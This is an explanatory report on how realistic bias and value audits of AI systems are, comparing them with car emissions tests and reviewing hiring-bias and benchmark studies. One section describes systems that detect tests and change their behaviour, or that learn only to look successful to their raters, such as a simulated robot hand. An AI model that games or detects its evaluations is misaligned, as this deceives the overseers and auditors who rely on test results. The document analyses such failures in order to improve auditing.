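# Ecological validity in regulatory audits of AI values and bias

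## What a value audit is, and why car emissions tests are the comparison

Regulators and large buyers have begun to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for bias and for the values they express. How useful these tests are depends on their ecological validity, which is how closely their conditions and results match those of ordinary use. Car makers and regulators have struggled with the same problem for about fifty years, because a car can meet a pollution limit in the laboratory and exceed it on the road.

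Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could detect an emissions test and temporarily switch to a low-emission mode, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A hiring experiment offers a rough parallel. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models (the systems behind chatbots) to screen job candidates whose applications differed only in signals of race or gender. When the prompt gave few details and told the models not to discriminate, four openly available models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then kept the instruction against bias but added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B,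 rose from 2 points to 11.

That gap favoured Black candidates over White ones, and every other bias that realistic detail produced in the study favoured Black candidates or women. The experiment shows that a few sentences of ordinary context can make a model fail a bias test it would otherwise pass, even if nobody designed the model to cheat. It does not measure discrimination against actual applicants, because the "realistic" version was still a simulation and no employer acted on the answers. Karvonen and Marks concede that this version mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, which any real screening would include.

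### Bias audits and value audits

A bias audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently. A value audit tests which moral, political or social priorities a system shows in its answers and actions. An auditor might check whether a chatbot leans toward one party when a user asks about taxes, or which of two patients it would treat first.

An audit involves more than a test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a proposal modelled on financial auditing, defines an assurance audit as an independent outside evaluation of a system against the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria must be concrete enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on the available evidence, and the audit must produce a result, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. This works fairly well for hiring rates but less well for values, because people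 can agree on what a chatbot wrote and still disagree about whether it was a good answer.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about that audit is public, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Some of the pressure for value audits comes from buyers. A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and an agency can hardly apply those standards without testing for values in some way.

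### Ecological validity and its neighbours

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, with a narrower meaning than most people give it now. He used it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. A banana's colour, for example, has high ecological validity as a cue to ripeness, while its sticker has almost none because ripe and unripe bananas are equally likely to have one.

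Researchers now commonly use "ecological validity" to mean that an experiment resembles real life, or that its results hold there. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces this change to later writers who confused Brunswik's correlation with his separate idea of "representative design", a method for choosing experimental conditions so that the results would generalise.

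A more workable version of ecological validity comes from clinical psychologists, who need to know whether a patient who does badly on a memory test will also struggle with the shopping. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, an overview of testing in schizophrenia, gives the common definition as the relationship between test performance and behaviour in real settings. It also distinguishes whether a test's demands resemble everyday demands from whether its results predict everyday behaviour. Resemblance is a matter of judgement, while prediction has to be checked against data, and a test can have one without the other. A car on rollers in a shed looks nothing like a car on a road, but that wouldn't matter if both gave the same exhaust readings. An auditor might write lifelike prompts for a chatbot and still get a score that doesn't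 predict how it behaves in conversations with customers.

Ecological validity is easy to confuse with external validity, which is the extent to which a result carries over to other people, tasks and situations in general. In an audit, ecological validity is the extent to which a result carries over to the setting where people ordinarily use the product. A bias score for a résumé screener might hold for the New York employers who use it (good ecological validity) but not for hospitals in Manila (limited external validity), and the New York regulator would have no reason to worry. Some researchers treat the terms as interchangeable, which hides this difference.

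Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. An auditor might give a language model a multiple-choice questionnaire about politics and report the results as its "political values". Even if the model answered identically in the laboratory and in use, it could still be doubtful whether the answers reveal anything that deserves to be called values. Emissions testing rarely raises this problem. A gram of exhaust gas is the same quantity wherever a laboratory weighs it, and the long dispute over car tests has been about where and how to measure, hardly ever about what the measurement means. Emissions testing can therefore teach an AI auditor a good deal about ecological validity but little about construct validity.

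The term "ecological validity" is itself open to a serious objection. Holleman and colleagues call the popular concept "ill-formed" and complain that researchers use it to criticize experiments they dislike without ever saying what a valid experiment would look like. They cite the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who said there is no such thing as a "real world" because nobody has given it any properties. The complaint is old. At the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike timed how long hungry cats took, over repeated trials, to escape from boxes they could open by pushing a latch. His critic Wesley Mills protested that a cat in a small enclosure will not act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had found no concrete fault with the boxes and had simply called them unnatural.

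Thorndike had a point, and an auditor who dismisses a bias test as "unrealistic" owes the same explanation that Mills did. But a regulator is better placed than Mills was, because it has authority over a particular product in a particular place and can write down the target setting. The setting might be, for example, résumé screening for office jobs by employers in one city, with the instructions those employers actually give the software. Brunswik's representative design requires this kind of specification. The researcher first specifies the conditions to which the results are meant to apply, then how the experiment represents them, sampling situations as carefully as a pollster samples people.

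The reply works best for a product with one job. A general-purpose chatbot may draft a will, console a teenager and debug a spreadsheet, so whoever specifies "ordinary use" must choose among settings or weight them, and other people can dispute the weights. The regulator also needs evidence about what people do with the product, because even a precisely specified test can be unrepresentative. Regulators have specified laboratory driving tests down to the second, and such tests can still be a poor sample of driving.

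### Type approval, test cycles and NOx limits

A government cannot test every car that leaves a factory, so it tests a few and permits the sale of the rest. This permission is called type approval. *Vehicle Type Approval*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes it as confirmation that production samples of a type of vehicle will meet specified performance standards. According to the trade publication Automotive World, the authority treats sample vehicles as representative of a type, and these samples are physically tested.

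An exhaust emissions test follows a test cycle, which is a fixed schedule of speeds. The car stands still in a laboratory with its driven wheels on rollers. A driver accelerates, cruises, brakes and idles according to the schedule while instruments measure the exhaust. Every car follows the same schedule, so the results don't depend on traffic and can be compared across cars and laboratories. The instruments measure several gases, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when fuel burns at high temperature, irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The NOx limit is the most NOx a car may emit per kilometre of the cycle and still pass.

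Approving a type of car on this basis requires two inferences, one from the sample car to all others of its type and one from the test rollers to the road. An AI audit requires similar inferences. The auditor examines one version of a system to certify what thousands of people will use, and uses answers to a fixed set of questions to draw conclusions about requests that no one has made yet. This similarity is the main reason for the comparison. The other reason is that emissions testing is older, so its failures and the attempts to fix them are on record, while most bias and value audits are too recent to have a record.

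### The impact ratio

The impact ratio in New York's bias audits corresponds to grams per kilometre in car emissions tests. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines it as the selection rate for one category of people divided by the rate for the most selected category. If a tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, auditors divide scoring rates in the same way.

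That number is exactly the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", part of the guidelines on hiring procedures that four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Under the current wording (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. The rule doesn't cover a ratio of exactly 0.80. Agencies are also supposed to consider the numbers behind the ratio. With 50 applicants in each group, selection rates of 24% and 30% mean 12 people against 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 in each group, they mean 1,200 against 1,500, which chance can't plausibly explain. Under the guidelines, a gap based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact even if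 the ratio is below four-fifths, and a gap with a ratio above four-fifths may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

Karvonen and Marks report a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, and the same gap can give very different ratios depending on how selective the employer is. If the favoured group gets interviews 80% of the time and the other group 69%, the 11-point gap gives a ratio of 0.86, which is above the 0.80 line. At 40% and 29%, the same gap gives 0.73, which is below it. When an employer interviews only one in ten applicants from the favoured group, a 2-point gap is enough to bring the ratio down to 0.80. An auditor who assumes a high selection rate may therefore pass a tool that would fail with a more selective employer.

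The federal guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department, one of their four original signatories, issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects this change to have limited practical impact on private employers. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. New York wrote the impact ratio into its own rule, so the city's auditors can keep calculating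 it even if the federal guidelines are rescinded.

### Four ways a passed test can mislead

Kovařík and colleagues point out that all testing assumes that behaviour during the test is informative about behaviour afterwards. In their example, there is an even chance that an AI coding assistant is a bad one, and a bad one would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, independently each time. The chance of a bad assistant passing 1,000 tests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so a clean pass lowers the probability that the assistant is bad from one half to less than 1 in 20,000. This result depends entirely on a bad assistant having the same 1% failure rate during the tests. If the flaw never appears under test conditions, a bad assistant passes as reliably as a good one, and the probability that the assistant is bad stays at one half however many tests it passes.

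The assumption can fail in four ways.

*The test conditions differ from real use.* No laboratory can run a car through every combination of speed, load and temperature that drivers will meet, so the test cycle leaves most of them out. Similarly, the bare hiring task left out the employer. This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong.

*The maker tuned the product to the test.* The engine settings that give the lowest emissions are usually different from those that give the best fuel economy or performance, and buyers pay for economy and performance. A maker therefore has an incentive to clean up the exhaust at the speeds and loads in the test cycle and do little about it at others. AI training can produce the same result without anyone planning it. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using human judgements of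 its attempts as the measure of success. The hand learned only to appear to grasp the object, because that was enough to earn a good rating.

*The product detects the test.* Volkswagen's software changed what the engine did when it detected a test, whereas a tuned engine runs the same program everywhere and happens to do best under test conditions. Like Volkswagen's cars, some smartphones contain software that changes their behaviour during tests, in this case by boosting performance during common benchmarks. This kind of response can also arise without anyone designing it. In an experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers tried to keep replication rates low by checking them in particular episodes, but the programs evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

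*The product tested is not the one supplied.* HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a later software update, according to the same paper. Type approval addresses this problem in principle. An older leaflet from the Vehicle Certification Agency explains that the authority records the product's specification and approves only that specification. It is harder to say what the specification of an AI system would have to include. In the hiring experiment, a new paragraph about the company changed the model's decisions, although the model itself stayed the same. An audit that records the model's name and version but not the employer's instructions may therefore approve a configuration that is never used on applicants.

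These failures need different remedies. Testing under more varied conditions will expose a product that does badly outside a narrow range, but it won't help if the supplier replaces the product the week after the audit. Checking that the product is still the same one won't fix an unrealistic test. The analysis below therefore treats the four failures separately and covers the evidence from cars before the evidence from AI.

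## How a fixed driving test came to understate real emissions

For about twenty years, the official fuel consumption of a new European car came from a laboratory test that lasted just under twenty minutes. Drivers used more fuel than the official figure, and the excess grew from less than 10% of that figure to about 40%. The test conditions were unrepresentative from the start, and manufacturers got better at preparing cars for them. Neither problem required software that recognised the test.

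The best evidence concerns carbon dioxide (CO2) rather than NOx. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2 when an engine burns it, so anyone who records the litres bought and kilometres driven can calculate a car's CO2 emissions without a laboratory. Those records aren't enough to calculate its NOx emissions.

### The New European Driving Cycle

The test cycle was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators last revised in 1997. It begins with an urban pattern that dates from 1970. The car idles for 11 seconds, takes 4 seconds to reach 15 km/h, holds that speed for 8 seconds and brakes to a stop. Then it does much the same at 32 km/h and at 50 km/h. The pattern lasts 195 seconds and covers just under a kilometre, and the driver completes it four times. A faster pattern then lasts 400 seconds and covers about 7 kilometres, mostly at 50 to 100 km/h, briefly reaching 120 km/h once.

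The whole cycle takes 1,180 seconds and covers 10.9 kilometres at an average of 33 km/h. The laboratory has to be between 20 and 30°C, and the air conditioning, lights and heated rear window stay off.

Regulators designed the cycle for lighter and less powerful cars. The driver takes 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, whereas by 2007 an average car could reach 100 km/h in nine seconds. The car spends 10 seconds at the test's top speed, so the test contains almost no motorway driving. The car also stands still for 280 seconds, nearly a quarter of the test. A stop/start system, which switches the engine off whenever the car stops, therefore saves more fuel in the laboratory than it does for most owners.

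The warm room and fixed schedule do at least keep results comparable between cars.

### Preparing a car for the test

A car on rollers meets no wind and climbs no hills, so a machine has to supply the resistance the road would. Technicians set this machine using "road-load" figures, which carmakers obtain by letting a car coast on a track and recording how quickly it slows. Under the NEDC, carmakers submitted these figures themselves. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that independent organisations found higher resistance when they repeated the measurements.

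The rules permitted other preparations or left room for them:

- *Tyres and bodywork.* Testers could pump the tyres above the recommended pressure, which reduces rolling resistance, and take off roof rails and the passenger's door mirror.
- *Weight.* The test weight left out optional extras, and the rules grouped cars into steps of roughly 110 kilograms. A maker who trimmed a few kilograms could drop a car into a lighter step.
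- *Battery charge.* The car could start with a full battery, which spared the engine the work of recharging it. On the road the driver has to pay for that energy sooner or later.
- *Driving and reporting.* The driver could stay up to 2 km/h below the scheduled speed, and the maker could declare a result 4% lower than the measured one.

Critics alleged that some makers went further, taping over the cracks between body panels and adjusting the brakes to reduce friction.

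Each of these savings is small, but they compound. If ten preparations each cut measured fuel use by 2%, together they cut it by 18%. An owner who drives an unprepared car exactly as in the test will then use 22% more fuel than the official figure.

### The size of the gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked this gap since 2012. It defines the gap as the difference between real and official emissions, as a percentage of the official figure. A car officially rated at 100 grams per kilometre (g/km) that emits 139 g/km on the road has a gap of 39%.

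The ICCT's first study used data on 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel purchases. By 2019, Tietge and colleagues had data on 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including fuel-card companies, leasing firms and motoring magazines. The table's 2014 figure comes from the 2015 edition, as reported in the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT: From Laboratory to Road*.

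| Year of cars | Gap in CO2 | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% | All sources |
| 2010 | 21% | Spritmonitor.de only |
| 2011 | 24% | Spritmonitor.de only |
| 2014 | 38% | 2015 edition |
| 2016 | 40% | All sources |
| 2017 | 39% | All sources |

None of these sources is a random sample of drivers. People who log their fuel use on a website may care more about saving fuel than others, although the Spritmonitor.de results closely match those of a German household survey designed to be representative. Company cars showed a larger gap than private cars in 2017 (42% against 36%), probably because their drivers have less reason to save fuel and spend more time at high speed. The ICCT gave the two groups equal weight.

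Magazines tested few cars and often drove them hard. The Spanish site km77.com drove its test route at high speed until 2016, when it lowered its maximum to the legal limit of 120 km/h and started later in the day to meet more traffic. For the 20 cars it measured both ways, the new method reduced the gap between test and use by an average of 18 percentage points. That is about as much as the gap grew between 2001 and 2011, so the size of the measured gap depends heavily on what the tester counts as use.

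The size of the gap between test and real-world figures is therefore uncertain. The ICCT's 2017 edition put it at 42% for 2016 cars, according to Wheels Within Wales' *mileage gap widens between test and true figures*, and two years later the estimate was 40%. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), which uses only Spritmonitor.de data and leaves out plug-in hybrids, puts the gap at 4% in 2001 and about 37% at its peak in 2016. The growth of the gap is much more certain, because it appears in all 15 sources and a constant bias in who reports their fuel use would not produce it.

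### Unrepresentative conditions and tuning

The NEDC did not change after 1997, so its gentle acceleration and warm laboratory can explain why there was a gap between test and real emissions in 2001 but not, by themselves, why the gap then roughly quintupled. Tuning cars to the test, however, should increase when a low result becomes more valuable.

The timing suggests that carmakers tuned their cars to the test. The gap between official and real CO2 emissions grew faster after 2007, as the European Union (EU) moved towards binding CO2 targets, which it adopted in 2009 with penalties for carmakers that missed them. Many governments also taxed cars according to their official CO2 figure. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, which is when engineers have the most freedom to suit a car to the test.

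Part of the rise in the percentage gap has an innocent explanation, because the same excess in grams is a larger percentage of a lower official figure. But the excess also grew in grams. The average official figure fell from 170 g/km in 2001 to 119 in 2017, and applying the ICCT's gaps to those figures gives an excess of about 14 g/km in 2001 and 46 in 2017. Official emissions therefore fell by 30%, while emissions on the road fell by only about 10%.

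The gap between test and road emissions also widened for a reason other than makers tuning cars to the test: air conditioning became nearly universal, and the test is run with it off. Stop/start systems are harder to classify. They save fuel on the road, but the long halts in the NEDC gave makers an extra reason to fit them.

Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that laboratory tolerances accounted for more than half of the gap and another that road-load figures accounted for more than a third. The estimates come from separate studies and may overlap, so they can't simply be added. But they suggest that tuning mattered more than new equipment. The gap stopped growing after 2015, possibly because makers had met their targets or had run out of tricks, but the ICCT could not tell which.

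### A more realistic cycle

American regulators had changed their laboratory tests much earlier. In 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency added two test cycles for pollutants, one with hard acceleration and high speeds and one in a hot room with the air conditioning running. Fuel economy labels have drawn on both since the 2008 model year. In a 2017 statement, republished by Brave New Europe as *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Uwe Tietge of the ICCT said that the gap had grown much less in the United States and that American consumers got very accurate figures. But Tietge credited independent checks on cars already on the road, so the American record does not by itself show that the extra cycles helped.

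Europe began replacing the NEDC in September 2017 with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The new cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres at an average of about 46 km/h and a top speed of 131 km/h, with sharper acceleration and less time stationary. The procedure also closed several of the loopholes by including the weight and drag of optional equipment, correcting for energy drained from the battery, and setting stricter rules for tyres and road-load measurements.

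For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 30% against NEDC figures and about 8% against WLTP figures. The gap shrank because the official figures rose, not because the cars became cleaner. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) puts WLTP results for combustion cars at 21% above NEDC results on average. If a car's real emissions are 1.40 times its NEDC figure, they are therefore about 1.16 times its WLTP figure (1.40 ÷ 1.21), so the Commission expected a gap of about 16% to remain.

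The changeover gave makers an incentive to record high WLTP results in 2020, because those results were to serve as the baseline for their 2025 targets. A higher baseline would make the targets easier to meet. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that makers would test the same cars twice, aiming for a low NEDC figure and a high WLTP one. The gap between WLTP and real-world emissions has risen since the first years of the new test, as one would expect if makers had inflated the early WLTP figures and then stopped, or if they were learning to tune cars for it.

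### Fuel meters in every car

Since 2021, new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance. Makers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, unless the owner objects, so regulators no longer have to rely on records kept by volunteers.

The Commission's first results covered about 617,000 cars registered in 2021, only 7% of that year's total. Petrol and diesel cars emitted 21% more CO2 than their official figures. But Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz supplied over two fifths of the sample, and the petrol and diesel cars in it were about 7% heavier than the average for new ones. Díaz and colleagues later used readings from nearly 8 million cars and found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Their estimate for 2023 using data from Spritmonitor.de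 was only 12%, perhaps because that site has few company cars.

Over the three years, Toyota's combustion cars averaged 9% above their official figures, while Renault's and Fiat's averaged 26%. Although these cars all passed the same test, buyers can't use the official figures to predict exactly how two makes will compare on the road. Part of the difference between makes may come from who buys each make and how those buyers drive.

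### Plug-in hybrids and the charging assumption

A plug-in hybrid has a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its emissions depend on how often the owner charges it, which a laboratory can't observe. The official calculation therefore includes a "utility factor", the share of distance that regulators expect the car to cover in electric mode.

Suppose a car emits 150 g/km when its battery is empty and nothing in electric mode. If the official calculation assumes that 80% of the distance is driven electrically (a utility factor of 0.8), the official figure is 0.2 × 150, or 30 g/km. If owners drive only 30% of the distance electrically, the real figure is 0.7 × 150, or 105 g/km, which is 3.5 times as much. This error comes from the assumed share of electric driving, so it would remain even if the engine's emissions were measured perfectly.

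The Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 139 g/km of CO2 on average in practice, about 3.5 times the official figure of 40 g/km and only 23% less than conventional cars. It concluded that owners charged the hybrids much less than the official calculation assumed.

The gap has grown since. Díaz and colleagues calculate that plug-in hybrids exceeded their official emissions by 265% in 2021 and by 401% in 2023. For cars registered in 2024, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports emissions of 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the test. It uses meter readings from 220,000 cars, published by the EU in September 2026. T&E campaigns against favourable treatment of these cars, but the readings are official data.

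A likely reason for the growth is that the utility factor rises with a car's electric range. If a bigger battery raises the factor in the example from 0.8 to 0.88 and owners charge no more than before, the official figure drops to 18 g/km. The real figure stays at 105 g/km, nearly six times as high.

Better charging habits would reduce the gap but not close it, because plug-in hybrids also burn fuel in electric mode. Researchers found that the engines did so for almost a third of the distance travelled in that mode, as the electric motors were too weak to work alone, according to the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*.

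An AI auditor who has to weight the many uses of a general-purpose chatbot can make the same kind of mistake.

The EU now has the data to correct its assumption about charging. It lowered the utility factors in 2025 and planned to lower them again on 29 November 2026. In a letter that March, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), carmakers and their suppliers asked the Commission's president to stop the second reduction. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that on 28 November the Commission proposed to postpone it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The Commission said this would give makers short-term flexibility and encourage longer electric ranges. EU members or the European Parliament can still object. From 2030 the Commission intends to update the factors regularly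 using real driving data.

### What the new test did not fix

For someone buying an ordinary petrol or diesel car, the WLTP figure is much more useful than the old one, though it is still nearly a fifth too low on average. The new test has done less for the climate. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions of new cars, excluding those with no exhaust emissions, fell by 16%, while their real emissions fell by 1%. The EU uses the official figures to judge whether carmakers meet their targets, so carmakers got credit for reductions that hardly happened on the road.

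Revising the driving schedule again would not remove that incentive. EU law asks the Commission to consider using data from the fuel meters to adjust each maker's results from 2030, so that a maker would no longer benefit from a growing gap between its test results and real emissions. Díaz and colleagues argue that the data would allow this adjustment as early as 2027.

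## How bias and value scores change under realistic conditions

An AI system, like a car, can do worse in use than in a test simply because the conditions differ. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) excludes such mismatches from the definition of a defeat device, the legal term for a feature that unlawfully weakens a car's emissions control outside the test.

The experiments below vary ordinary conditions, such as the details in a prompt or the form of a question, and measure how much the score changes. None of them observes real users, so they show how sensitive the scores are but not how large the gap between test and use is for any product on sale.

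### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks also ran their hiring experiment on GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three leading commercial models of 2025. With a bare prompt and an instruction against bias, the models showed almost no racial gap in interview rates. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and culture and asked for a plain yes or no, all three favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap vanished when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

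An employer might reasonably write any of these instructions, and it isn't apparent from reading them which will produce a gap. The figures are also averages over four versions of the instruction against bias, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted every phrase praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which suggests that those phrases didn't cause it. Gaps also appeared with anonymous résumés that hinted at race only through an affiliation with a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or with Georgetown or Emory.

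Reading the models' explanations would not have helped an auditor find the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Editing a model's internal representations of race and gender kept the gap between groups below 2.5 points in every test, but this requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

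*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used one fixed prompt and a much larger sample. The study created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 American entry-level job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen models decided whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

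Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

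These gaps are smaller than the ones Karvonen and Marks found when they included company culture in the prompt. Gao and colleagues gave the models the firm's name, the job title and the location, but no description of the company. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this omission explains the smaller gaps. Still, two careful audits of hiring by language models can report gaps of 1 point and 9 points without either being wrong.

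### Interviews, salaries and summaries

The score also depends on which decision the auditor looks at. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models processed every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert, and each time estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment.

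The male version got the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The recommended jobs differed much less, and men were only slightly more likely to be pointed towards management. In contrast, when Gao and colleagues tested interview decisions for gender bias, ten of the twelve later models favoured women and the other two showed no gap. The two studies used different models and résumés, but together they suggest that a system could favour women when selecting candidates for interview and still estimate higher salaries for men. An audit that calculated impact ratios from interview decisions alone would miss the pay gap.

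Part of the salary gap comes from wording. Keita and colleagues used adjectives such as "empathetic" in the female versions of résumés and "decisive" in the male versions, because people often describe women and men that way. They then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives, so only the name, title and pronouns differed. The male versions still got higher salary estimates from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert. Employers set this role in a single line of the prompt, so an auditor who writes a different line may get a different result.

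Real hiring software may also pass text from one step to the next. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied this by generating nearly a million summaries of 1,073 résumés, changing only the candidates' names. Changing the names mainly affected how the summaries praised or judged the candidate, rather than the facts they gave, and these differences made later hiring judgments less stable. If the model that makes the final decision reads only summaries in use, an auditor who tests it on the original résumés will miss this effect.

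### Direct and indirect questions

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that the easiest test for prejudice, asking a model for its opinion of a group, can be misleading. The language models they tested spoke well of Black Americans when asked directly, but judged speakers of African American English harshly and suggested less prestigious jobs for them. According to Keita and colleagues, who cite the study, instructions to be fair hid the bias only at a surface level. Testing how a model responds to dialect is closer to ordinary use, because people always write to a chatbot in their own dialect but few ask for its opinion of an ethnic group.

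*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts that asked about the same groups in seven forms. Some prompts asked the model to choose between two groups for a position of authority, while others asked it to fill in a blank in a sentence. The score is the share of answered prompts in which the model picked the stereotype, so 0.5 means no overall preference. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on the choices about authority and resources but 0.57 on sentence completion.

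Kumar and colleagues' main claim is that models resist stereotypes on obvious tests and reproduce them on subtle ones, but GPT-5.4-mini scored worse on the obvious test. This is partly because the score excludes refusals, and the model refused 23% of the obvious questions, which is arguably the right response to them. The evidence that the form of the question matters is stronger than the paper's explanation of why. Kumar and colleagues all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools and has an interest in showing that ordinary benchmarks fall short.

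### Benchmarks and writing tasks

Developers often report a model's score on a bias benchmark, a standard set of questions that lets buyers compare products. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked in *Bias in Language Models* whether such scores identify the least biased model for an ordinary task. They called the usual questions "trick tests" because researchers contrive them to bring out bias.

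In one trick test, researchers gave the model sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked whom "he" referred to, then repeated the question with "she". The model counted as biased if it did better when the pronoun fit the stereotype. In another test, the model continued a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to male and female words.

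For the realistic side, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers, and short exercises for people learning English. The researchers covered 40 occupations and counted the pronouns in the results. They applied the same three measures to both kinds of test:

- *Stereotype* is how far the genders follow the usual association with each job.
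- *Neutrality* is how far each job departs from an even split between men and women, in either direction.
- *Skew* is the overall tilt towards men or women across all jobs.

The gender skew across two jobs can be zero even when neither job is close to an even split, as when every nurse in the stories is a woman and every engineer is a man.

The study covered seven models, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM family. Among the Llama models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three trick tests. The study also compared the models on three measures in each of three writing tasks, and that model was the least biased in only two of these nine comparisons. Picking a Llama model at random would be right in three of the nine on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern.

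The study made only nine comparisons among three models, which are now old, and covered only gender and occupation. The three writing tasks also gave conflicting results, which is a bigger problem for auditors. Replacing a trick test with one realistic task is therefore not enough, because a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write skewed language exercises.

Later work mostly supports the doubts about benchmarks. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) converts a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, BBQ, into stories for the model to continue, and the two versions give inconsistent results. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's internal associations and bias in its applications. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes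 Fail?* (2026) examines detectors that look for bias in a model's internal representations. The detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on artificial text but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the findings as mixed, with some studies reporting a stronger link between built-in bias and bias in use when people steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the conflict to researchers measuring the two kinds of bias with different formulas. That criticism doesn't apply to Lum and colleagues, who used the same formulas for both. A benchmark score is probably somewhat informative, but buyers can't assume that it ranks products correctly for their own purpose.

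### Political questionnaires

Many researchers have tested the politics of language models with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each proposition, with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that gave this test to language models (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

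Röttger and colleagues first removed the pressure to choose an answer. Four of the ten models they tried then never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the propositions. In 63% of the invalid answers the researchers examined, the model argued both sides rather than refusing outright.

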